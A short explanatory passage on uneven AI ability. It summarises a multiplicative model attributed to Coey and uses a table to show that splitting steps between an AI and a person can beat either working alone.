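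Uneven ability does less damage when people can take over the steps that AI does badly. Coey uses an economic model in which a job's output is the quality of every step multiplied together, so one bad step reduces the value of the others.

| Who does the work | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| AI | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| AI for steps 1 and 2, person for step 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

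The AI is much worse than the person at the whole job, but the two together do better than either alone. Coey grants that many jobs are hard to divide this neatly, and that the gain shrinks when every part mixes tasks the AI does well with tasks it does badly.

To divide the work, people also need to know which step the AI does badly. A jaggedness profile or a table of error types can help when the weakness is lasting, such as reading clocks. It doesn't help with a rare slip in step 1, because everyone has good reason to leave that step to the AI.
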